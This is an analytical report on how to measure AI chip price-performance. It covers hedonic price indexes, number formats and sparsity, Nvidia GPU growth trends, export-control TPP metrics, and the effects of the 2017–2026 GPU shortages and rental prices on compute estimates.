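The coefficient *b* measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and *d* measures the change in price between the years at constant speed. The regression shows a 26% fall when fitted to all five prices in the table and a 50% fall when fitted only to each chip's first price. The 50% figure is closer to what buyers experience, because few would pay $10,000 for chip B when chip C offers the same speed for half as much. The regression on all prices gives chip B's second-year price full weight regardless of how many units sell at that price.

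Price per FLOP/s is a special case of the hedonic method in which speed is the only characteristic and *b* equals 1, so a chip twice as fast should cost twice as much. That assumption is reasonable for a developer who can replace one fast chip with two slower ones, but less so for someone who needs a single fast processor.

Real processors often resemble the example. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) describes how Intel introduced the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price in 2017. The newer chip had the same number of cores and power rating, but its base clock speed was 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz. The price per gigahertz therefore fell by 10%, but a matched-model index would show no change.

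### How Intel's fixed prices hid improvement

Over the 2000s, Intel became less likely to cut a processor's list price soon after introducing it. Byrne and colleagues found that it cut the price within four quarters of introduction for every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced between 2004 and 2009, and only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

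A matched-model index could pick up technical progress indirectly while Intel was still cutting old chips' prices to keep them competitive with new ones. When those cuts became rare, the official US producer price index for processors nearly stopped falling. To check whether progress had really slowed, Byrne and colleagues built hedonic indexes from Intel's price lists. They measured quality first by scores on SPEC, a set of benchmark programs, and then by technical characteristics such as clock speed and number of cores. The table gives the average annual fall in price.

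| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

All the indexes fell at similar rates until 2004, then diverged. Byrne and colleagues prefer the index in the second row, which fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, seven times as fast as the official index.

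"Early prices" are those from a processor's first four quarters on sale. If Intel gave hidden discounts on ageing chips, its later list prices were higher than what buyers paid. If it did not, the old chips presumably sold in small numbers, as chip B would in the example, and the authors had no sales figures to weight them by. Either way, including list prices for older chips makes the fall look too slow, which probably explains why the index using all prices fell only 27% a year after 2009.

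Using only the first price of each model would have left much less data, and people who buy a chip as soon as it appears may be unusual customers. A check using only those first prices showed a decline of 47% a year from 2009 to 2013, so the main result does not depend on the four-quarter limit.

With the 42% annual fall in quality-adjusted price found in this study, a buyer with a fixed sum could get only about 23% more performance each year. The gain would have been 72% if price were proportional to performance, but in the regressions for 2009 to 2013, a processor with twice the SPEC score cost about six times as much. The 23% figure is the one comparable with trends in FLOP/s per dollar.

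AI services offer a recent parallel. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the list prices that companies charged for access to language models between January 2025 and July 2026. Matched-model methods showed prices falling about 7% a year, while a hedonic index based on benchmark scores showed them falling about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the hedonic decline came in two months when new models entered the market. Those rates don't measure chip prices, but the same statistical problem arises wherever companies improve quality through new products and leave the prices of old ones unchanged.

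### Did progress slow down after all?

The economist Kenneth Flamm reached a different conclusion about Intel in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). He also used the company's price lists, but controlled for technical characteristics instead of benchmark scores. His hedonic price index fell only 2.9% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. A matched-model index from the same data fell 2.2% a year and the official index fell 3.7%, so on this evidence the official figure was about right. The method could detect rapid change, since the hedonic index had fallen 37% a year between 2006 and 2009.

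Flamm argues that a real slowdown in technology explains much of this. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. Annual gains in SPEC scores dropped from about 60% in the late 1990s to between 17% and 25% after 2005. Figures that Intel showed investors in 2012 also suggest that its cost per transistor went from falling about 30% a year to falling 18% a year. The Intel evidence is shaky, because the company's revised figures in 2015 showed that costs had fallen more slowly in the past and were now falling faster. Flamm suspects that Intel had changed its definition of transistor density.

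Flamm disagrees with Byrne and colleagues mainly about how to measure quality. They argue that Intel kept improving performance in ways that clock speed and similar specifications miss, and their own index based on such specifications also fell much more slowly. Flamm replies that a small set of characteristics explains 99% of the variation in benchmark scores between processors, so a hedonic regression should include them. These characteristics also affect what a chip costs to make.

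Neither estimate is fully convincing. If performance was growing by at least 17% a year and Intel's costs were still falling by a similar percentage, a price decline of 2.9% looks too small, unless Intel kept nearly all the benefit as profit. Flamm acknowledges that Intel may have passed on less of its savings to buyers. The 42% figure depends heavily on using SPEC scores as the only measure of quality. The dispute does show that a flat matched-model index can mean either that progress has stopped or that it is appearing in new products.

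The US government changed its method in January 2018, when its official index began using hedonic regressions for desktop processors, according to *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The regressions include a benchmark score and technical characteristics, which the BLS selects by testing how well different combinations predict prices. The first regression gave an estimated price rise of 0.7% for the quarter, but the standard error was about six percentage points, too large to show whether prices had risen or fallen.

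Such imprecision is a serious problem for hedonic indexes of AI chips because there are so few chip models. Adams and Sawyer tested several hedonic formulas on simulated processor markets. In small samples, a simple regression with one term for the change over time was more accurate than more elaborate versions, even when they measured accuracy against the elaborate version's result for the whole market. Adding separate terms for new and departing chips improved accuracy only above roughly 500 observations, while Epoch AI's sales-weighted series covers 24 chips.

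Estimating compute can avoid part of the problem. A statistician measuring inflation has to decide what buyers value in a processor, but a researcher estimating a developer's FLOP/s has already decided which characteristic to measure. The researcher can divide price by speed without estimating what buyers would pay for more memory or lower power use. This doesn't require a regression on two dozen products, though the result still doesn't measure how much useful work the chips do.

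### Switching to a cheaper supplier

Buyers can also get more for their money by changing suppliers. In *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, Byrne, Kovak and Michaels studied more than 6,000 purchases made between 2004 and 2010 from foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other firms. Chinese foundries charged 17% less on average than Taiwanese ones for silicon wafers with the same technical specifications.

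A matched-model index omits the saving customers get by switching to a Chinese foundry. When the foundry starts offering a technology, it has no earlier price to compare with, so its price enters the index only in the second period the technology is offered. The index then measures changes from a price that was already low.

Part of the 17% gap may reflect worse service at the cheaper foundries rather than a saving. To separate the two, Byrne, Kovak and Michaels looked at how the gap changed over time. It was widest soon after a Chinese foundry entered and had shrunk to about 8.5% after five years. Switching foundries is expensive, so a newcomer has to offer a discount to win customers, but the need for this discount fades as new designs replace old ones. They therefore treat the remaining 8.5% as a difference in quality and the rest of the early discount as a real saving. With this correction,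 prices fell 11.4% a year, compared with 10.5% in the matched-model index. After ten years, the uncorrected price level would be about 11% too high.

If a developer moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs, a price series limited to Nvidia would miss the saving, while a sales-weighted series covering both suppliers would count all of it, even if the developer had to rewrite software or got less useful work from each operation. Epoch AI notes that Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. If both kinds of chip stay on the open market for several years, the remaining price gap could show how much of the TPU's on-paper advantage buyers consider real.

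### When a launch price is the better datum

AI Impacts preferred street prices because they include price cuts on old graphics cards. A launch price or first-year average is better in cases like Intel's, where the maker keeps its posted price fixed and most customers buy the chip while it is new. These early prices are closer to what buyers paid and easier to compare across generations. Later prices reflect few purchases and make the trend look too flat.

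This holds only if customers could actually buy the chip at about its launch price, or at a similar discount in every generation.

Street prices are the better guide to the level for graphics cards like the HD 5850, whose price fell by more than a quarter while it was still an attractive purchase. AI accelerators look more like Intel's later processors. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's price fell only 13% in two years, a small change compared with the near-doubling in value that came with the GB200. This is only modest support for using early prices for accelerators, because the H100 is the only chip whose price Epoch AI allowed to change.

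A researcher who uses launch prices should date them by when customers bought the chips. Blackwell chips first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024, but they did not make up most of the spending until two quarters later. If price-performance grows 49% a year, treating a new generation as standard half a year too early overstates how much compute a developer could buy by about 22%. If the delay were the same for every generation, the growth rate would not change, and the researcher could correct the level by moving the whole series six months later.

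## What counts as an operation

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, and the speed can vary greatly depending on which operations are counted. Epoch AI's hardware dataset lists Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, at $15,000 and gives the speeds in the first five rows below. The last row includes a doubling of speed that the chip can reach in theory on suitable data.

| Operations counted | Speed (trillion per second) | Speed per dollar (billion per second) |
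|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 19 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit, ordinary units | 78 | 5.2 |
| 32-bit (TF32), tensor cores | 160 | 11 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 310 | 21 |
| 8-bit whole numbers, tensor cores | 620 | 41 |
| 8-bit whole numbers, with sparsity | 1,240 | 83 |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest, a far larger gap than any discount or shortage would cause.

### Formats, tensor cores and sparsity

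A number format stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so shorter formats involve more rounding. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, and Epoch AI notes that developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips supported them. Shorter formats also need less circuitry and memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits generally doubles a chip's peak speed.

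Tensor cores are circuits that multiply grids of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. An ordinary arithmetic unit completes one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017, each of Nvidia's first tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

Chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, even though the chip performs them as one step. A researcher who mistakes a count of multiply-adds for a count of operations will be off by a factor of two.

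Sparsity means that many of the numbers are zero. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two in every group of four numbers are zero, which in theory doubles the speed. Most models don't have this pattern unless developers impose it. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that imposing it tends to make a model less accurate and takes extra effort in training. Qualcomm has an interest in the comparison because it sells chips and usually quotes "dense" speeds, which don't rely on sparsity. Even so, dense speeds are the safer basis for a price series.

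### How a change of format bends the trend

A chipmaker can announce a much higher speed with each generation by quoting a shorter number format or by assuming sparsity. For example, the version of "Huang's law" that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in 2024 shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. But the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The shorter format accounts for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, and annual growth drops from 138% to 84%.

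The same thing can happen by accident in a price series. Suppose price-performance in any one format grows 30% a year, or 8.2-fold in eight years. A researcher who uses 16-bit speeds for the first four years and 8-bit speeds for the last four will find a 16-fold gain. Comparing the first and last values gives growth of 42% a year, but fitting an exponential trend gives 48%, because a jump in the middle of a series steepens the fitted line 1.5 times as much as the same gain spread evenly. Over the next eight years, growth at 48% a year would give a 23-fold gain.

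The 16-fold gain is real for a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers, but such switches cannot continue indefinitely. A developer already using 4-bit numbers can halve the number of bits only twice more, to 2 and then to 1.

A series fixed on 32-bit numbers avoids this error but leaves out gains that AI developers use. Nvidia's tensor cores supported 16-bit numbers from 2017 but 32-bit numbers only from 2020, so a 32-bit series shows their effect three years late, or never if it counts only ordinary units. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed grew 51% a year with tensor cores included. They cite a study by the economist Martin Baily and others that found 23% using only ordinary units. Counting tensor cores explains only part of that gap, because Baily's data also include consumer cards. Bergal's three price trends also depend on which operation is counted.

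Even the label "32-bit" can refer to different kinds of arithmetic. The TF32 format in the A100's tensor cores stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with fewer digits. Del Sozzo's team treats it as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which raises the A100's counted 32-bit speed eightfold.

A forecaster can keep the series in one format and add each switch to a new format as a separate, one-time gain, dated to when developers made the switch, which may be years after the first chip supports the format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used to train 272 notable models. The two main 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of new models. Training with 8-bit numbers was just emerging in May 2025 and would become standard around 2028 at the same pace. The largest developers are probably ahead of that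 schedule, since early adopters tended to train unusually large models and many large developers no longer publish which format they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats 8-bit numbers as already widespread for running models and for training at major laboratories.

### Growth in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

The MIT study by Del Sozzo and colleagues is the most detailed recent estimate of growth in a fixed format. It covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. The researchers took peak speeds mainly from Nvidia's documents, using the speed of a chip's tensor cores if it had them and of its ordinary units if it didn't. Chips from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and ran 16-bit calculations on their 32-bit units, so the researchers used the 32-bit speed for those.

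For the per-dollar analysis, they used only the 68 GPUs with known launch prices. For each measure *Y* they then fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

log(*Y*) = *a* + *β* × year

Annual growth is *e*^*β* − 1, and the doubling time is ln(2)/*β*.

| Measure | GPUs | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 102 | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
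| Launch price | 68 | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 68 | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 68 | 31.3% | 2.5 years |

Counting sparsity raises growth in 16-bit speed per dollar to 49.7% a year. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the comparable figure from Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is 45% a year, rather than the inflation-adjusted 49%.

The missing prices do not seem to have distorted the speed trend. In a regression of this kind, growth in speed per dollar equals growth in speed divided by growth in price, for the same chips. Multiplying 1.408 by 1.148 therefore gives the speed growth of the 68 priced GPUs, about 62% a year, which is almost the same as for all 102. However, the year of release explains only about half of the variation in launch prices.

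Del Sozzo's team compare their annual growth rates with those from Epoch AI's studies of 2023 and 2024:

| Format | Speed, MIT | Speed, Epoch AI | Speed per dollar, MIT | Speed per dollar, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| 32-bit | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |

Del Sozzo's team at MIT gives two reasons for finding faster progress than Epoch AI did. First, Epoch AI included about 170 devices of many kinds, some of them rarely used, while the MIT study covers only the product line that dominates AI work. Second, Epoch AI fitted separate trends for ordinary units and tensor cores, while the MIT team put them in one series because the two compete for space on the chip. The MIT study therefore counts the switch from ordinary units to tensor cores as progress. Combining them is the right choice for measuring what developers gained, since developers did move their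 work to tensor cores.

The disagreement is smaller for speed per dollar, which is what matters when estimating compute from spending. The 26-point gap in 16-bit speed shrinks to 11 points per dollar, and the 23-point gap in 32-bit speed almost disappears. Nvidia's data-centre chips gained speed faster than the wider group, but their prices also rose faster.

The 40.8% rate is less secure as a forecast. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 together made 16-bit computation roughly ten times faster. These gains came near the middle of an 18-year series, where a jump strongly affects the fitted slope. In the extreme case where the whole gain was a single step that did not affect prices, removing it would cut growth in speed per dollar from 40.8% to about 16% a year. Some of the gain was surely ordinary progress between generations, so the underlying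 rate should be higher than 16%, but neither innovation can be repeated. The researchers doubt that their trends will continue, because many of the improvements came from measures such as shorter number formats that may soon yield less.

### Is Total Processing Performance neutral?

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a measure from US export controls on AI chips that puts different formats on one scale:

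TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bits per number

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's dense speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, and a chip's official TPP is the highest value that any of its formats gives. The A100's tensor cores have a TPP of about 5,000 with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. On chips like this, TPP is the same for each format. Epoch AI gives the same reason for saying that the choice between TPP and operations in a single format rarely matters.

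The newest Blackwell chips are an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300's 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, rather than the usual two times. The GB300, a version of the same chip, has a similar ratio. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs at 1.08 million trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 15,000 trillion per GPU. The table compares the GB300 with the GB200.

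| Format | GB200 dense speed (trillion per second) | GB200 TPP | GB300 dense speed (trillion per second) | GB300 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

Nvidia's labels make these speeds easy to get wrong. Its DGX GB300 page labels the rack's 8-bit speed "without sparsity", which would give 10,000 trillion operations per second per GPU and a TPP of 80,000. But a table from the hardware news site Wccftech lists 10,000 trillion as the sparse speed and 5,000 trillion as the dense one. The dense 4-bit speed rose by half from the GB200 to the GB300, while the sparse one stayed at 20,000 trillion, so a series of sparse 4-bit speeds would show no improvement.

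The GB300's 4-bit speed sets its value in Epoch AI's price series, judging by Epoch AI's published comparison with the P100. The P100's TPP is 19 × 16, or about 300, and Epoch AI gives the GB300 roughly 200 times the P100's performance. That implies a TPP of about 60,000, which corresponds to the 4-bit speed.

At 16 bits, the GB300's performance per dollar drops by a third, from 2.33 to 1.55 times that of the H100. This is below the GB200's 1.76. The next table shows the sales-weighted average recalculated with only this change.

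| Quarter | Average as published | Average with the GB300 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1.91 |

The fitted growth rate falls from 49% to about 40% a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.0 years. The new rate is still within Epoch AI's 90% interval, but over ten years it gives a 29-fold gain instead of 54-fold. In the nine-year comparison with the P100, the improvement in performance per dollar falls from 37-fold to about 25-fold.

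The same 4-bit speed affects estimates of how far export controls hold back other countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, which the United States has agreed to let Nvidia export. At 8 or 16 bits, the ratio is about 2.3. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the think tank IFP estimates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China if Blackwell chips are counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they are counted at 4 bits.

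The extra 4-bit speed seems worth counting for running models, but its benefit for training is much smaller so far. According to Nvidia results reported by Tom's Hardware, the GB300 ran the DeepSeek R1 model 45% faster than the GB200, close to the 50% rise in peak 4-bit speed, although better software contributed. For training, the cloud company Lambda reports in *MLPerf Training v5.1* that a small model trained only 13% faster on B200 chips with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers, though the peak speed is twice as high. In Nvidia's training tests, prediction errors with 8-bit numbers closely matched those with 16-bit numbers, while 4-bit numbers gave slightly larger errors.

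Dense 8-bit speed is therefore a better common measure than TPP for estimating a developer's total compute, at least until 4-bit training is routine. Epoch AI also uses it to count H100-equivalents. By that measure a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, but its TPP is 3.8 times the H100's. A researcher who used a price per unit of TPP to estimate H100-equivalents would overstate the compute in a purchase of GB300s by about half.

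TPP can also understate a developer's gains. A developer who switches training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations from the same chips, but their TPP does not change because it gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. That weighting makes sense for tracking hardware, but not for comparing how much training two budgets can pay for.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

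All these figures are peak speeds, which Nvidia calculates at a chip's "boost" clock rate. The chip can sustain that rate only briefly before it gets too hot. If programs always achieved the same share of peak speed, the trend would be unaffected. But if that share fell from 40% to 30% over five years while peak speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, achieved speed per dollar would grow only 33% a year.

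The main reason to expect such a fall is that arithmetic has become faster much more quickly than memory. A chip's achieved speed cannot exceed either of two limits:

- its peak speed
- memory bandwidth × operations performed per byte fetched from memory

Nvidia's C870 of 2007 could perform 0.35 trillion operations and fetch 76.8 billion bytes per second, so it had to perform about 4.5 operations for each byte it fetched to reach its peak speed. The B300 can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 7.7 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 290 operations per byte. In the MIT study, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth grew 32.5% a year across all the GPUs, or almost 17-fold in a decade.

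A program that performs 100 operations per byte could in principle use all of the C870's peak speed but only 34% of the B300's. The program's maximum possible speed grew about 53% a year between the two chips, while the chips' peak speed grew about 63%.

Programs differ widely in how many operations they perform per byte. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of 16-bit numbers takes about 2*n*³ operations and moves at least 6*n*² bytes, which is at most about *n*/3 operations per byte. Grids of 900 by 900 are large enough in principle to keep a B300 busy, and training involves many large multiplications. Generating text for a single user is much less efficient, because the chip performs only two operations with each 16-bit parameter it fetches. At one operation per byte, the B300 would reach about 0.3% of its peak. Serving hundreds of users at once lets the chip use each fetched parameter for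 all of them, so the share of peak it achieves depends on how a company runs its models as well as on the chip.

New hardware can also raise the share of peak speed that training achieves. Lambda found that the GB300 trained models 27% faster than the GB200, even though its official runs used 8-bit numbers, for which the two chips have the same peak speed. The GB300's larger memory and faster circuits for one step of the calculation may explain this. If the 27% gain applies generally, the GB300 offers about 12% more training per dollar than the GB200, whereas the recalculation at 16 bits suggests it offers 12% less.

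Software can have a larger effect. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, Nvidia quadrupled the text GB200 systems generated per unit of power within a few months, without changing the hardware. That result is for one model, which Nvidia had a strong incentive to optimise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 estimates more broadly that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Output per unit of peak speed therefore rose by almost 80%. For running agents, at least, the trend in peak speed per dollar recently understated how much more a developer could do with the same budget.

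## Shortages, booms and other short-run conditions

Chip prices can rise sharply even when the chips themselves haven't changed. Factories need months to increase output, so if demand jumps or a component runs short, sellers raise prices until enough buyers drop out. Suppose deliveries fall by 20%, and every 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 1.5%. The price then has to rise by 16% to bring demand down to supply. A 25% jump in demand with unchanged deliveries would have the same effect. In either case, a dollar buys 14% fewer FLOP/s.

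A price series makes technical progress look too slow if it ends during a shortage, and too fast if it starts during one and ends afterward. Graphics cards have gone through three major shortages since 2017, so most recent series include at least part of one.

### The mining boom of 2017–18

People "mine" some cryptocurrencies by running repetitive calculations, and in 2017 graphics cards were the best hardware for mining Ethereum. As Ethereum's value rose, miners bought cards in bulk. Nvidia's GTX 1070 launched at $379 in 2016, but by early 2018 shops were charging $600 or more for it.

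The boom falls in the later part of Asya Bergal's street-price series for AI Impacts. To see whether it explained the slow fall in her prices, she refitted the single-precision trend using only data up to the end of 2016. The time for the price of an operation to fall tenfold changed only from 17 years to 16, equivalent to a fall of 13.4% a year instead of 12.7%.

The boom had little effect partly because it came after six years of other data. The series also continued for about a year after prices eased, which pulled the line back towards the earlier trend. In addition, Bergal's method uses the lowest price per operation on the market, which could come from cards that miners did not want.

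The 16-year figure may come from only two years of data, however. The text and summary table on the AI Impacts page both give 2011 as the start of the shorter fit, but a footnote labels the calculation "2015 to 2016". The label may be a copying error, because the half-precision check covers those two years.

The half-precision check contains a clearer error. It equates a pre-boom fall of 14% a year with a tenfold fall in about 8 years, but at that rate a tenfold fall takes about 15 years. The full series, which includes the boom, gives 10 years. If the 8-year figure is correct, the boom slowed the measured trend, as expected. If the 15-year figure is correct, the trend was faster with the boom included, so something other than the boom must have dominated the result.

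### The shortage of 2020–22

The next shortage began in late 2020. The pandemic had raised demand for computers, chip factories had little spare capacity, and rising cryptocurrency prices brought the miners back. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 at $699 in September 2020, but at times in 2021 resellers asked more than twice that.

A card at double its launch price provides half as many FLOP/s per dollar, which cancels about two and a half years of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs released up to 2021. Prices returned to around launch level in mid-2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value, and Ethereum stopped using mining that September. A street-price series ending in 2021 would have shown progress collapsing, an effect that had largely disappeared a year later. A launch-price series would not have shown the episode at all.

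### The memory shortage of 2026

The 2026 shortage started with memory chips, which AI data centres were buying in huge quantities. Graphics card prices were at their lowest in November 2025, according to TechSpot (2026), whose surveys record the cheapest in-stock card of each model in ten countries. By July 2026, the price of DDR5, the standard computer memory, had more than quadrupled, but graphics cards cost on average only 16% more than at launch.

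The delay occurred because retailers were still selling cards they had bought months earlier, and high prices had slowed sales, so this stock lasted longer. Retailers told TechSpot that new deliveries of 16 GB GeForce cards already cost them 10% to 15% more. Retail prices can therefore lag behind costs by months. A researcher looking at shop prices in July would have seen little sign of the coming rise, but in August TechSpot (2026) found that prices had risen 15% in one month.

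The table shows the lowest US prices from these surveys.

| Card and memory | Launch price | Nov 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Rise since Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $429 | $400 | $500 | $570 | $730 | 83% |
| RTX 5070, 12 GB | $549 | $480 | $630 | $600 | $800 | 67% |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | $1,999 | $2,500 | $3,700 | $3,980 | $4,900 | 96% |
| Radeon RX 9070, 16 GB | $549 | $540 | $610 | $620 | $630 | 17% |

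Only the prices of these cards changed, so FLOP/s per dollar fell by 40% for Nvidia's RTX 5070 and by 14% for AMD's RX 9070. A price series built from Nvidia's cards would have shown a much larger shock than one built from AMD's.

Prices kept rising in the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that cards were 35% more expensive than three months before. A 35% rise from July's average, which was 16% above launch price, puts cards about 57% above launch price.

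The RTX 5090's price rose the most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* put the cheapest US offer on 1 September at $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier. By mid-November the lowest price at the retailer Newegg was $6,599, 3.3 times the launch price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

German prices for the RTX 5090, which has a list price of €2,099, fell late in November. Timm (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090*, reported on 25 November that the lowest price had dropped from just under €8,000 to €7,499 as more stock arrived. Five days later, Westphal (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*, found prices below €7,200. Westphal suggests that some prices may have dropped because nobody would pay the extreme ones.

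The shortage continued. The cheapest RTX 5080 Timm found in stock cost €1,968, up from €1,340 in August. WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) also reports a rumour that Nvidia is cutting deliveries of gaming GPUs by another 20% to 30% between November and January.

The measured size of the shock also depends on which offers a survey counts. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* used the median of Newegg's listings and found that the RTX 5080 rose only 3% between June and early August, to $1,500. TechSpot's lowest US price for the card rose 24% between July and August, to $1,550. The lowest price should not be above the median, so the two August surveys were probably taken on different days of a rapid rise. When prices change this quickly, a researcher should record the exact date of each one.

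Prices in a single country can be misleading too. The lowest US price for an RTX 5050 rose 35% between September and October, from $310 to $420, but the increase was small in most of the other countries TechSpot tracks.

### Would 2026 pass Bergal's test?

A simple calculation can show how much the 2026 prices would distort a long trend. Suppose a researcher records one price per operation each autumn for ten years. For the first nine years, it follows Bergal's pre-boom trend exactly, falling tenfold every 16 years. In the tenth year a shortage raises the price to *m* times its trend value. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all ten prices changes the annual rate of decline by

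ln(*m*) × (*t*₁₀ − mean of *t*) / Σ(*t* − mean of *t*)² = ln(*m*) × 4.5 / 82.5

A price 50% above trend, which is close to the average premium over launch prices in October 2026, reduces the logarithmic rate of decline by 0.405 × 0.0545, or 0.022, from 0.144 to 0.122 a year. A tenfold fall then takes 18.9 years. The table compares this result with other cases.

| Prices used in the fit | Years per tenfold fall | Ten-year gain in price-performance |
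|---|---|---|
| Nine yearly prices, shortage excluded | 16.0 | 4.2-fold |
| Ten yearly prices, last one 50% above trend | 18.9 | 3.4-fold |
| Ten yearly prices, last one 2.5 times trend | 24.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Five yearly prices, last one 50% above trend | 36.7 | 1.9-fold |
| Thirteen yearly prices, tenth one 50% above trend | 16.8 | 3.9-fold |
| Ten years of monthly prices, last four months 50% above trend | 16.9 | 3.9-fold |

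With yearly prices, including the 2026 shock adds almost three years to the estimated time for a tenfold fall, compared with one year for the mining boom. The effect shrinks to less than a year if prices return to trend and the researcher collects three more years of data. Bergal's series continued after the mining boom, which similarly limited the boom's effect.

A monthly series would still give an acceptable estimate for now, because the steepest price increases affect only its last few months. But if prices stayed 50% above trend for another year, the estimated time for a tenfold price fall would rise to about 19 years. A short series is more sensitive, and with only five yearly prices, a single unusually high one more than doubles the estimated time.

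The effect could be smaller with Bergal's method, which follows the cheapest operations. If the best buy were a card like the Radeon RX 9070, which in August cost 15% more than at launch, the ten-price fit would give 16.9 years. By the autumn this advantage was shrinking, because Radeon prices were rising faster than GeForce prices.

### Rental prices

Developers who rent chips face a separate set of prices, and shortages affect each price differently. An advertised rate is what a cloud provider lists for anyone who wants a chip immediately. A spot rate is the current market price for spare capacity, which the provider can often take back at short notice. A contract rate is what a customer agrees to pay over months or years, usually for many chips at once.

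In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialised AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A budget of $1 billion a year rents about 41,700 H100s at the lower rate and about 32,300 at the higher one. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, so it should be closer to what developers pay, though it isn't a contract rate for a whole data centre.

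The index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, even though newer chips offer far more computing power per dollar. Rent on old chips should fall when there are enough new ones, but when new chips are scarce, customers who can't get them bid for old ones instead. The index fell 1.8% in the last week of that period, though, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

EconoTimes does not name the publisher of either figure. Companies such as Ornn and Silicon Data publish their own H100 rental indexes, and Nvidia's executives sometimes comment on rental prices when they present the company's results. Figures from such different sources do not form a single series. For example, the October index is 41% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of $1.95 an hour for Anthropic at the end of 2024, but some of that difference comes from comparing a large customer's terms with open-market prices rather than from a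 change in prices between the two dates.

Long contracts also delay the effect of a shortage. Suppose a developer rents all its chips on three-year contracts, a third of which come up for renewal each year. If market rates rise 30% and stay there, the developer's average rate is only 10% higher after a year. Any extra chips it rents cost the full 30% more. An estimate of the compute it already has should therefore use the average rate, and an estimate of how much it can add should use the market rate.

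### When nobody can buy at the posted price

Sellers sometimes run out of hardware instead of raising prices enough to match demand to supply. They then ration what they have, and a price in a list or database no longer shows what buyers can get.

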